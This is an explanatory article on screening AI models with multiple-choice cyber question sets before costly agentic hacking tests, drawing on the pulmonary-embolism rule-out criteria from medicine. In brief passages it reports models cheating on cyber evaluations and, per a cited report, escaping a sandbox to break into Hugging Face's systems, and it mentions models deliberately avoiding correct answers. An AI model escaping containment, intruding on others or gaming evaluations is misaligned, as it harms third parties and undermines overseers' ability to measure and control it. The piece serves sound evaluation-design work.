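# When a low score on a cheap cyber knowledge test can excuse an AI model from hands-on hacking tests

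## What a cheap cyber screen is asked to decide

Language models can write code, explain how software fails and, with the right tools, break into computers. The companies that build them and the government bodies that check them try to measure how much a new model could help an attacker, mainly in two ways. A knowledge question set is a fixed list of questions about security, usually multiple choice, which a program scores as the percentage answered correctly. In an agentic cyber test, the model uses tools over many steps to try to find or exploit weaknesses in a target system.

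The question set takes hours to run, while the agentic hacking test can take weeks. Evaluators could save time by giving every model the questions and skipping the hacking test for those that score poorly, much as a doctor uses a blood test to decide who needs a scan. This is safe only if models that do badly on the questions are very rarely good at hacking.

### What the two tests involve

*CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024) is a typical question set. Its largest version has 10,000 questions with four options each, on subjects from cryptography to disaster recovery. One example is "Which web server dominates the market according to web surveys?" The answer was Apache in 2015 and Nginx by 2024, so correct answers can change over time. Random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-4o, the best of the 25 models in the first trial, scored 89% on the full set. The same model's score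 could vary by three or four percentage points between runs, so a model near a pass mark could pass on one run and fail on the next.

Writing the questions takes a lot of work, but only once. Tihanyi and colleagues report more than 200 hours of expert checking. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) introduced CSEBenchmark, a set of 11,050 questions. Its reviewers spent 672 hours on questions that a language model had drafted, and another 100 on corrections.

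A score from such a set doesn't show how the model reached its answers. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model earns the same mark whether it guesses the right option, rules out the wrong ones or understands the subject. Its example is WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has leaned towards open-ended questions partly for this reason. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (2024), AISI researchers Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen described question-and-answer testing as the broadest and fastest tool they had, but said a full assessment would always combine it with other methods, such as longer tasks.

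An agentic test is usually a capture-the-flag challenge, which the model passes by finding a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a target system. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used Cybench, a collection of 39 such challenges from professional competitions. The model works inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where it can type commands and run Python programs. It reads the output, tries something else, and submits a candidate flag when it finds one.

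Larger tests simulate a whole network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes one called "The Last Ones", which is set in a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

### Where the expense lies

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a single test item. A multiple-choice question from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, cost $0.006. Tasks from four agentic benchmarks, none of them about hacking, cost $0.38 to $1.89 each, or roughly 60 to 300 times as much.

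That ratio overstates the difference in fees between a long question set and a short suite of hacking puzzles, which can cost about the same. Ten thousand questions at $0.006 each cost $60. Kassianik and colleagues gave each model three tries at the Cybench challenges, and the fees for a whole run were between about $30 and $95, except for models that refused nearly all the work.

But evaluators can shrink the question set much further. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), researchers have cut the computation needed for static benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping the ranking of models almost the same, but the best reduction for agentic benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Puzzles are also among the smaller agentic tests. One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at an AISI network cost about $85, and AISI averages over ten attempts, so testing a model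 on a single network costs about $850. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments in which model use is priced), and that tests on too small a budget underestimate what newer models can do.

The figures from Kassianik and colleagues leave out infrastructure and analysts' time, which probably make up much of the real burden. Someone has to read what the model did. In AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), staff worked through 6,390 records of test runs, many of them dozens of pages long. Skipping that step is risky, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

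Unlike a multiple-choice test, a hands-on hacking test also carries the risk that the model will escape its sandbox, so someone has to keep it contained. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's models escaped an internal cyber evaluation in July 2026 and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get material that helped them cheat on the test.

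More intensive testing also takes longer. In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out three tiers of testing. Light automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard tier with manual work took one to two weeks for the tests alone, and the most intensive tier took several weeks. Worrying results at one tier triggered testing at the next.

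### The decision as a table

The screening rule works the same way. An evaluator sets a cut-off score on the question set. Models that score at or above it are screen-positive and go on to the agentic test, while models that score below it are screen-negative and are exempt from that test. In 2024, AISI listed as an open scientific question how far results from one tier of testing can substitute for results from a higher tier, since the cheaper tests may produce false negatives.

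Answering that question requires running both tests on the same models, including those the screen would have exempted, and counting the results. The agentic test is the reference standard, the more thorough test whose result is treated as correct. In an invented example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous by that standard.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screen-positive** (sent to the agentic test) | 9 | 45 | 54 |
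| **Screen-negative** (exempted) | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity and specificity each come from a different column of the table. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the screen flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous models it misses, 1 of 10, or 10%. Specificity is the share of harmless models it lets through, 45 of 90, or 50%.

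The negative likelihood ratio puts the two columns together:

negative likelihood ratio = false-negative rate ÷ specificity = 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.2

The negative likelihood ratio is the factor by which a negative result multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous. Before the screen, those odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 0.2 gives 1 to 45, which matches the one dangerous model among 46 exempted in the bottom row of counts. *The accuracy of diagnostic ultrasound imaging for musculoskeletal soft tissue pathology* cites a common rule of thumb in medicine that a ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence for ruling a disease out, and the invented screen's ratio of 0.2 does not meet that threshold.

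The one-in-46 figure depends heavily on how many of the 100 models were dangerous to begin with. If 50 were dangerous and the screen kept its sensitivity and specificity, it would miss 5 and correctly release 25, so one exempted model in six would be dangerous. When dangerous models are rare, even a bad screen can look good. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, an evaluator who exempts all of them without testing is right 99 times. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* raises the same problem with the medical slogan that a negative result on a sensitive test rules a disease out. How much a low score can reassure an evaluator depends on the screen and on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand.

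The table also assumes that the agentic test's result is correct. Habibzadeh (2025) explains in *Diagnostic tests performance indices* that a gold standard in medicine makes no errors by definition. No agentic cyber test is close to error-free. When Kassianik and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 on Cybench, the model refused all 117 attempts before using any tools and scored zero. They attributed the refusals to a policy filter and did not treat the score as evidence that the model lacked ability. An evaluator who took that zero at face value would record a capable model as "not dangerous". If the screen had also exempted the model, the table would count the exemption as a success.

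### Moving the cut-off

Evaluators cannot easily change what a question set measures, but they can choose the cut-off score. Suppose the cut-off in the invented example was 60% correct. Here is what might happen to the same 100 models with cut-offs of 50% and 75%.

| | Cut-off 50% | Cut-off 60% | Cut-off 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless models flagged | 63 of 90 | 45 of 90 | 18 of 90 |
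| Sensitivity | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| False-negative rate | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Specificity | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| Agentic tests to run | 73 | 54 | 25 |
| Models exempted | 27 | 46 | 75 |
| Dangerous models among them | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Lowering the cut-off sends more models to the agentic test, dangerous or not, so sensitivity rises or stays the same while specificity falls or stays the same. Habibzadeh describes the same trade-off for blood tests. Here, catching the last dangerous model requires 18 more unnecessary agentic tests.

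Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the cut-off. The 75% cut-off sorts 79 of the 100 models correctly, compared with 54 for the 60% cut-off and 37 for the 50% cut-off, but it also lets three dangerous models skip the hands-on tests.

Lowering the cut-off helps only if the dangerous models that the screen misses score just below it. Suppose the one missed model had scored 30%. Dropping the cut-off from 60% to 50% would add the same 18 needless tests and still miss that model, and the negative likelihood ratio would worsen from 0.2 to 0.33. Evaluators sometimes leave a safety margin, which is a gap between the cut-off and the score at which danger seems to begin. This protects against small errors, such as a score that varies by a few points between runs, but not against a model that scores very low on the quiz and still hacks well.

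### Ruling out, ruling in, and the cost of each error

Ruling out a danger means concluding from a negative result that it is absent. This calls for a highly sensitive test, because such a test seldom misses a real case. Ruling a danger in, or concluding from a positive result that it is present, calls for a highly specific test, which seldom raises a false alarm.

The invented screen is lopsided in this way. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* describes a quiz in which researchers asked doctors whether a medical test with the same figures, 90% sensitivity and 50% specificity, was more useful for ruling a disease in or out. A negative result divides the odds of disease by five, while a positive one multiplies them by only 1.8, so the test is more useful for ruling disease out. The cyber screen is likewise more useful for ruling danger out. Of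 the 54 models it flags, 45 are harmless, so nobody should call a model dangerous because it did well on multiple-choice questions.

An exemption rule can tolerate false alarms because the agentic test corrects them. A model flagged by mistake goes on to that test and is cleared, and the evaluator loses some money and a few weeks. But if the screen misses a dangerous model, the model is exempted from the agentic test, so the error stays hidden until someone tests the model for another reason or an attacker uses it.

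Poor specificity is acceptable only up to a point. A screen that flags every model has perfect sensitivity but saves no agentic tests. At the 50% cut-off above, the evaluator still runs 73 of 100 agentic tests, in addition to the screen.

The number of needless hands-on tests worth running to avoid one missed capability depends on what the developer can still do after release. Gekker and colleagues describe the two errors for safety evaluations in general. Missing a critical capability can lead to decisions with serious risks, while too strict a test puts needless constraints on a useful model and can undermine the evaluation's credibility. If a model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can still tighten safeguards or withdraw access after a late discovery. AISI notes that these options are permanently lost once an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, is released.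 A single cut-off for both kinds of model seems hard to defend. Medicine has a formula for this kind of trade-off, called the test threshold, which gives the probability of disease below which a further test is expected to do more harm than good.

### Dangerous at what level

All the figures so far depend on a column headed "dangerous", a term that is undefined until someone specifies a level of capability. CSIS considers what the attacker already has in skills, money and access, and a model matters to the extent that it supplies what is missing. The same model might transform what a novice can do but add little to what a state's intelligence service can do.

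The capability levels in use differ widely. AISI sorts its shorter cyber tasks into four grades by the human experience they require: a technical background with little security knowledge, one to three years in the field, three to ten years, and more than ten years. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, a model crosses the threshold if, at least 10% of the time, it can write code that spreads between machines inside a network and does damage. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is much higher. One way for a model to reach it is to find, without human help, unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them, also without help.

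Whether a model counts as dangerous depends on where the line is drawn. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the elite on FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware. The model counts as dangerous if the line is set at the hard challenges, but not if it is set at the elite ones. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the line while they design the test, because arguing about it after the results are in does far more harm.

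Changing the skill level that counts as dangerous changes the screen's error rates, even if every model's score stays the same. Suppose the first table, with its 100 invented models and 60% cut-off, defined danger as expert-level hacking, and that lowering the definition to what someone with two years' experience can do makes 40 models qualify. The screen still flags 54 models and exempts 46, but it might flag only 30 of the 40 dangerous ones and exempt the other 10. Sensitivity would then drop from 90% to 75%, and more than one in five exempted models would be dangerous. Evidence that a cut-off works for expert-level attacks therefore doesn't show that it works for simpler attacks, which far more people would like help with.

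The kind of hacking matters as well as the level. AISI found in 2024 that a model's performance could differ greatly between cyber domains, and warned that a low result in one is not enough to judge the others. A general question set hides such differences by combining the domains into one percentage. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 *CyberMetric* questions fall under penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. Another 3,500 cover compliance, disaster recovery, official guidelines and internet standards documents, and a model could lose many marks on these without being any worse at breaking into systems.

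## A medical precedent: the rule that ends testing for a lung clot

Emergency doctors already use this kind of exemption rule. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that lodges in an artery of the lung. It can kill suddenly, but some patients have only vague chest discomfort and normal vital signs, so doctors often test for it. They usually start with a blood test called D-dimer and, if it is positive, order a CT angiogram, which scans the lung's arteries after an injection of dye. Kline, Courtney and colleagues (2008), in *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*, suggest that easy access to these tests and fear of lawsuits have led doctors to test many people at very low risk. Radiation from the scan slightly raises the risk of cancer, and the dye can cause dangerous reactions.

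The Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria, or PERC, let a doctor stop before the blood test. The patient must meet all eight:

- age under 50
- pulse below 100 beats a minute
- blood oxygen of at least 95% while breathing ordinary air
- no coughing up of blood
- no use of oestrogen
- no earlier clot in the lung or a deep vein
- no surgery or injury in the past four weeks that required a hospital stay or a breathing tube
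- no swelling in just one leg

The checklist applies only to patients the doctor already considers low-risk, meaning that the doctor's overall impression puts the chance of a clot below 15%. Jeffrey Kline, the emergency physician who led the work, told MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, that he wanted objective backing for doctors who have considered a clot but don't really think a test is necessary. A patient who fails even one item screens positive, though the doctor may still decide against testing, according to MDCalc.

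### Deriving the test threshold

Some patients who meet all eight criteria do have a clot. Accepting that makes sense only if testing them all would do more harm than good, and it can, because treatment is risky too. Doctors treat clots with anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting and sometimes cause major bleeding. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out the probability of disease at which the harms and benefits of testing balance. The calculation needs six quantities:

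- *p*, the probability that the patient has the disease
- *S*, the probability that the test is positive if the patient has it (the test's sensitivity)
- *F*, the probability that the test is positive if the patient doesn't have it (one minus specificity)
- *B*, the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease
- *H*, the harm of treating a patient who doesn't
- *R*, the harm of the test itself

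The last three must be in the same unit, such as the chance of death. Take a doctor who neither tests nor treats as the baseline, with a value of zero. A doctor who tests, and treats everyone with a positive result, can expect a net gain per patient of:

*p* × *S* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *F* × *H* − *R*

The first term is the benefit to patients whose disease the test finds. The second is the harm to healthy patients who get treatment by mistake, and the third falls on everyone who takes the test. Setting the total to zero and solving for *p* gives the test threshold:

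test threshold = (*F* × *H* + *R*) ÷ (*F* × *H* + *S* × *B*)

Below this probability, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Pauker and Kassirer also derived a higher threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing.

EP Monthly's *The Mathematics of Syncope*, an article for emergency physicians about fainting, puts numbers into the formula for lung clots. It assumes that the scan detects 85% of clots and gives a false alarm in 10% of patients without one. Treatment carries a 1.2% risk of major bleeding, and testing carries a 0.003% risk of serious harm. If treatment lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points, the threshold is:

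(0.10 × 0.012 + 0.00003) ÷ (0.10 × 0.012 + 0.85 × 0.05) = 0.00123 ÷ 0.0437 = 2.8%

The threshold rises to 5.5% with a benefit of 2.5 points and falls to 1.4% with a benefit of 10 points. The calculation also weights a major bleed as heavily as a death, which raises the threshold.

Kline, Mitchell and colleagues (2004) used the same method to calculate a threshold of 1.8% for PERC in *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients*. They put the risk of testing at 0.006%, twice the figure in EP Monthly. With that risk and the magazine's other inputs, the threshold is 1.8% if treatment saves about eight of every 100 patients with a clot. The 2008 paper rounded it to 2%.

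The threshold is only as reliable as these inputs. Lessler, Isserman and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Low-Risk Patients for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism*, built a separate model and got a threshold of 1.4%. Their result depended most on five inputs: the risk of major bleeding, deaths from kidney failure caused by the dye, cancers caused by the scan, and the death rates of treated and untreated clots. They found little good data on any of these for low-risk patients.

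Doctors may also find the conclusion hard to accept. *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department* says the threshold implies a "mathematically optimal miss rate" and warns that clinicians who insist on a lower rate may do more harm than good.

The same formula works for AI models. *S* is the share of dangerous models that the agentic test catches, and *B* is the damage avoided by catching one. *F* is the share of harmless models that the test wrongly flags as dangerous, *H* is the cost of restricting one of them needlessly, and *R* is the cost of running the test. Suppose the test costs $100,000 and catches 80% of dangerous models, and catching one avoids $50 million of damage. Suppose also that 5% of harmless models fail the test, at a cost of $1 million each. The threshold is then $150,000 ÷ $40,050,000, or about 0.4%. With the invented screen's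 60% cut-off, one of the 46 exempted models (2.2%) was dangerous, so by this calculation all 46 should have taken the agentic test. If the damage avoided were $500 million, the threshold would drop to about 0.04%.

### The evidence for PERC

Kline, Mitchell and colleagues started with 21 pieces of information about 3,148 patients at ten American hospitals and used a statistical model to discard the least useful items one at a time until eight remained. They then tested the checklist on two new groups. The first group was 1,427 low-risk patients for whom doctors had ordered a D-dimer, and 8% of them had a clot. Among those who met all eight criteria, the rate was 1.4%, or about five people in 360. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data, ran from 0.5% to 3.0%, so the true rate could have been above the 1.8% threshold.

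The second group was 382 people who were short of breath but whom nobody suspected of having a clot. The checklist missed no clots in this group, but fewer than 60 people met all the criteria, so the true rate of missed clots could have been as high as 6.2%.

The much larger 2008 validation by Kline and colleagues enrolled 8,138 patients at 12 hospitals in the United States and one in New Zealand. Doctors had ordered a test for a lung clot for every patient, and they recorded their suspicion and the checklist items before seeing the result. Nobody skipped a test because of PERC. The researchers followed every patient for 45 days through medical records, phone calls and death records, and two clinicians had to agree on whether each patient had a clot. The team decided before the study began that the rule would succeed if the upper end of the confidence interval for the rate of clots or deaths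 was below 2% among patients with low suspicion who met all eight criteria.

In all, 561 patients (6.9%) had a clot in the lung or a deep vein. The rule would have exempted 1,666 people, a fifth of the patients. Fifteen of them had a clot and one other died, of cancer. That makes 16 in 1,666, or 1.0% (confidence interval 0.6% to 1.6%), so the rule passed. Kline and colleagues noted that doctors miss clots at a similar rate when one of the usual tests, a D-dimer or a CT scan, comes back negative.

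This 1.0% is the share of exempted patients who had a bad outcome, though the paper calls it the false-negative rate. By the definition used for the cyber screen, the false-negative rate was 16 of all 617 bad outcomes, or 2.6%, so sensitivity was 97.4%. Specificity was only 21.9%, so most patients without a clot would still have gone on to testing.

A European study then showed how much the result depended on how common clots were among the patients. Hugli, Righini and colleagues (2011), in *The pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC) rule*, applied the checklist to the records of 1,675 patients from six emergency departments, where 21.3% had a clot. Among patients who met all eight criteria, 5.4% had one (interval 3.1% to 9.3%). These percentages imply a negative likelihood ratio of about 0.21, not the 0.70 given in the paper's abstract. Kline and colleagues had found a ratio of 0.17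 for the checklist without the doctor's judgement. Even with that lower ratio, 4.4% of the exempted European patients would have had clots, because clots were so common in the study group as a whole.

All these studies compared the checklist with tests that doctors carried out anyway. The PROPER trial was the first randomised trial in which doctors used the checklist to decide who went untested. *Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events* (2018) describes how 14 French emergency departments each used PERC for one period and their normal procedure for another, in random order. The researchers enrolled 1,916 low-risk patients, 962 of them in the PERC periods, and followed them for three months. They had decided in advance to accept PERC if it raised the rate of missed clots by less than 1.5 percentage points.

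One clot was found during follow-up in the PERC group (0.1%) and none in the other group. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference was 0.8 percentage points, well within the margin. The share of patients who had a CT scan fell from 23% to 13%.

The trial may have been too small to detect a difference because so few clots were missed, according to EBSCO's summary. The researchers had planned for a miss rate of 1.5% under normal care. The trial also excluded pregnant women, patients with dangerously low blood pressure or oxygen, and anyone the researchers could not follow up, according to Core EM, an emergency medicine education site. At the first visit, doctors found 14 clots in the PERC group and 26 in the normal-care group. That gap could be due to chance. If it wasn't, doctors using PERC overlooked about a dozen clots, nearly all of which caused no detected trouble within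 three months.

Medical bodies still disagree about PERC. MDCalc lists American emergency physicians and Britain's NICE among those that recommend it for low-risk patients, but the 2019 European cardiology guidelines don't recommend it for anyone, citing a lack of evidence.

### Why sensitivity drops on mild cases

A test usually detects obvious cases more easily than mild ones, so researchers who measure its sensitivity mostly on obvious cases will overstate how well it detects mild ones. This spectrum effect matters for an exemption rule because doctors apply the rule to patients who don't look ill.

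MDCalc describes two studies that found different sensitivities for PERC. In an international registry of 48,903 people with confirmed lung clots, only 346 met all eight criteria, a sensitivity of 99.3%. Those 346 tended to have milder disease. At a British hospital, PERC missed three clots among 940 patients whom a scoring system had rated as unlikely to have a clot, a sensitivity of 91.4%. The British figure is based on only about 35 clots, and the registry figure is probably too high because the registry could not include clots that no doctor looked for.

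The 2008 study shows the same pattern within one set of patients. Doctors considered 5,425 patients low-risk, and 3.0% of them, or about 163, had a clot. Fifteen of those with clots met all eight criteria, so the checklist missed them and caught about 91%. Among patients whom doctors suspected more strongly, the checklist missed nine of about 400 clots, so it caught about 98%. The published sensitivity of 97.4% is for the doctor's judgement and the checklist together, so it counts every patient under stronger suspicion as flagged, even one who met all eight criteria.

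In Hugli and colleagues' study, the checklist did even worse among low-risk patients. Its negative likelihood ratio in that group was 0.63, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.06. A ratio of 1 means that a negative result doesn't change the estimated probability of a clot.

A cyber screen could look good for the same reason. If the models in a validation study are either excellent hackers or very weak ones, almost any question set will separate them. The models an evaluator might wrongly exempt are those just over the danger threshold, and the screen's sensitivity among them could be much lower.

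### "SnNOut" and what it leaves out

Medical students learn the mnemonic "SnNOut": if a test is highly **s**e**n**sitive, a **n**egative result rules the disease **out**. In 2004, Pewsner and colleagues cautioned against relying on it, because how well a negative result rules out disease also depends on the test's specificity. For example, a machine that flags 97 of every 100 people at random has a sensitivity of 97%, but it also flags 97% of healthy people, so its specificity is 3%. Its negative likelihood ratio is 0.03 ÷ 0.03 = 1, which means a negative result doesn't change the probability that the patient has the disease.

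PERC is much better than that, but it is weaker than its sensitivity suggests. Combined with the doctor's judgement, it had a negative likelihood ratio of 0.12, slightly above the rule-of-thumb limit of 0.1. The exemption worked largely because clots were already rare among the patients. Kline and colleagues calculated that if the checklist were used without the doctor's judgement, the clot rate among exempted patients would be below 1% only where the rate among all patients assessed was below 6%.

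Sensitivity also depends on what researchers count as a miss. Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Chest X-Rays with No Significant Findings*, tested software that picks out normal chest X-rays so that radiologists needn't read them. In 156 of 9,579 cases, the software found nothing wrong but the original radiologist had reported an abnormality. Two radiologists re-examined these images and decided that 147 of the findings, such as healed rib fractures, didn't matter. That left nine misses, all mild, and a sensitivity of 99.8%. If all 156 had counted as misses, the sensitivity would have been about 97%.

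The second reading may well have been right, since a healed rib doesn't need urgent care. But the researchers had no CT scans or patient follow-up to confirm it, and the radiologists made these judgements after the software had given its results. An evaluator could do something similar by deciding, after a screen has missed a model, that the model's successful attacks were too minor to count as dangerous.

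### What carries over to AI models

Doctors can defend using PERC because Kline and colleagues tested it against 561 confirmed clots and found out what happened to the patients it would have exempted. The researchers also set an acceptable miss rate before they had the results, and limited the rule to patients whom a doctor already thought unlikely to have a clot. A cyber screen could copy the last two features fairly easily. An evaluator can publish an acceptable miss rate in advance and exempt only models that already seem unlikely to be dangerous based on other evidence, such as their size or general ability.

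The first two are harder. Hospitals see thousands of patients with chest pain, and one patient's clot has almost no bearing on whether the next patient has one. There are far fewer AI models, and many are closely related. Testing ten versions of the same underlying model is more like examining one patient ten times than examining ten patients. Follow-up is also difficult, because a hidden ability that starts causing harm doesn't bring the model back to its testers the way a missed clot can bring a patient back to the emergency department.

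The agentic test will miss some dangerous models in addition to those the screen misses. Böttcher and Felder (2025) show in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* that when testing stops at the first negative result, the tests' combined sensitivity is the product of their individual sensitivities, provided that their errors are independent. If a screen flags 90% of dangerous models and the agentic test then detects 80% of those, the two together catch 72%.

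Lung clots also stay the same from year to year, so a rule derived from American patients before 2004 could still work in French hospitals in 2016. Even so, Kline and colleagues advised each hospital to try the rule on its own patients before relying on it. AI models change with every release. A developer might train the next one heavily on using tools and fixing code, which could make it much better at hacking without raising its score on multiple-choice questions. The cut-off would then rest on evidence from models unlike the one being screened.

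## WMDP-Cyber: what a score on multiple-choice security questions measures

What a question set covers partly determines whether a model can get better at hacking without scoring higher on it. Several developers use WMDP-Cyber, the security part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, covering knowledge that could help someone plan an attack. Of these, 1,987 are cyber questions, each with four options.

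A group of academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. The group included the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. The whole benchmark cost more than $200,000. The writers first described how an attacker would proceed, then wrote questions that might come up at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

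| Part of WMDP-Cyber | Questions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 271 | General security knowledge |
| Reconnaissance | 20 | Finding out about a target, for example through search engines |
| Weaponisation and vulnerability discovery | 1,242 | Reading code, decoding network packets, knowing what security tools are for |
| Exploitation | 272 | Software for launching attacks, such as Metasploit |
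| Post-exploitation | 182 | Software for keeping secret control of a machine |

More than 60% of the WMDP-Cyber questions are about finding flaws and preparing ways to exploit them. Li and colleagues emphasized these steps because they consider them the hardest part of most attacks. Once someone has packaged an exploit into a tool, people with much less skill can use it.

The researchers also wanted to publish the questions without helping attackers. They aimed to test knowledge one step removed from dangerous knowledge. For example, they included questions on how to take a program apart to see how it works, but avoided topics such as how to attack a power grid. The team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question, but not the cyber questions, because most of the concern was about biology and chemistry.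 Lawyers checked the benchmark against US export controls.

### What Li and colleagues claimed for a score

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while a model with a high score may still be harmless because it can't combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. If they are right, the questions would be a good way to rule out danger but a poor way to confirm it. They suggest that a model above some threshold could go on to fuller testing, but they don't name the threshold or propose exempting the models below it.

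Li and colleagues tested two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on 122 biology questions they had withheld from the public set because they were sensitive. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after the researchers removed biology knowledge from the models. This suggests that the public questions are a fair substitute for more dangerous ones, but it doesn't show whether scores on either set predict what a model can do. The paper reports no similar comparison for cyber questions, and it warns that multiple-choice questions may miss hazards that appear only in end-to-end tests.

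GPT-4 had the highest cyber score in the 2024 paper, at 55.3%, but recent models do far better. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives 91% for Grok 4.20 and 79% for the older Grok 4. SpaceXAI's later *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 90.1% for Grok 4.6 and 83.2% for Grok 4.5. A 60% cut-off, which no model in the 2024 paper reached, would require hands-on tests for all four. A low score could therefore exempt mainly models some way behind the leaders, or specialised ones.

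### Guessing and sampling error

Part of a score can come from lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among the four options on the rest. Then:

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

Solving for *k* gives the usual correction for guessing:

*k* = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

Correcting GPT-4's score of 55.3% for random guessing among four options gives (0.553 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.40, so it may have answered only about 40% of the questions correctly without guessing. The correction assumes that a model either answers correctly without guessing or picks at random from all four options, but models can often rule out an option or two.

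Correcting for guessing keeps the models in the same order, so the screen selects the same models as long as the evaluator also corrects the cut-off. An evaluator who corrects only the scores could exempt a model that should take the agentic test. For example, a raw score of 65% is above a raw cut-off of 60%, but it becomes 53% after correction.

Luck also affects scores, because the 1,987 questions are only a sample of those the writers could have asked. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

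1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

At a score of 50% on the full set, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,987), or 2.2 percentage points either way, and at 90% it is 1.3 points. If an evaluator uses only 200 questions to save money, the margin at 50% grows to 6.9 points. These figures assume the questions are independent, so the true margins are wider if many questions test the same few facts.

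The difference matters near a cut-off. If the cut-off is 60%, a model that would average 63% over a very large number of similar questions would score below it about 0.3% of the time on a full-length set and about 17% of the time on a set of 200. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval with each WMDP-Cyber score, while the two Grok documents give only the percentages.

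Scores for a single stage of attack are much less certain. The margin of error is about 6 points for the 272 exploitation questions and 22 points for the 20 reconnaissance questions, so an evaluator can't conclude from those 20 questions that a model is bad at scouting targets.

A model guessing at random on the full set would score between 23% and 27% about 95% of the time. A score well below 23% therefore needs an explanation other than ignorance. The model may have refused to answer, given answers that the scoring program couldn't read, or avoided the right answers on purpose.

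### Errors that lower a score

Adding questions reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't remove errors that push every run in the same direction. For an exemption rule, the dangerous errors are those that lower scores, because they can move a capable model below the cut-off.

If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a mark. Li and colleagues give no estimate of how often this happens, but they revised the questions soon after publication. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, the team fixed formatting and text-encoding faults and removed some cyber questions in April 2024. The cyber set shrank from 2,225 questions to 1,987. Yi-34B's score rose from 45.8% in the paper's first version to 49.7% in the revised one, so a cut-off chosen on the old set may not suit the new one.

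Grok 4.20 matched the answer key on 91% of the questions, so no more than about 9% of the key can be wrong, unless the model had learned the key's mistakes or happened to make the same ones. Even a smaller share of errors could matter. If 5% of the key were wrong, a model that would score 68% with a correct key would score about 65%. Key errors lower the scores of the most knowledgeable models the most. They don't change the expected score of a model that guesses at random, because it is equally likely to match a wrong key answer as a right one.

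Refusals can lower the score more. If the scoring program counts a refusal as a wrong answer, the model in this example would drop from 65% to just under 60% by refusing only 8% of the questions. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) say in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that models rarely refuse WMDP questions because the questions are mostly harmless. But they worked with Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, which are now old. Newer models can have stricter filters for cyber topics, and Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench attempt when Kassianik and colleagues tested it.

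Dombrowski and colleagues avoid the problem by reading the answer from the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as its first word. Their program takes the most likely letter, so it gets an answer even if the model would have refused to write one. Li and colleagues also scored models by their most likely letter, but warned that a model may know more than these probabilities reveal. To check, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to pick out the right answers from a model's internal activity. On models from which they had removed the knowledge, the probe did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that those models knew little more than their low scores showed. An evaluator with access to a model's internals could run the same check before granting an exemption.

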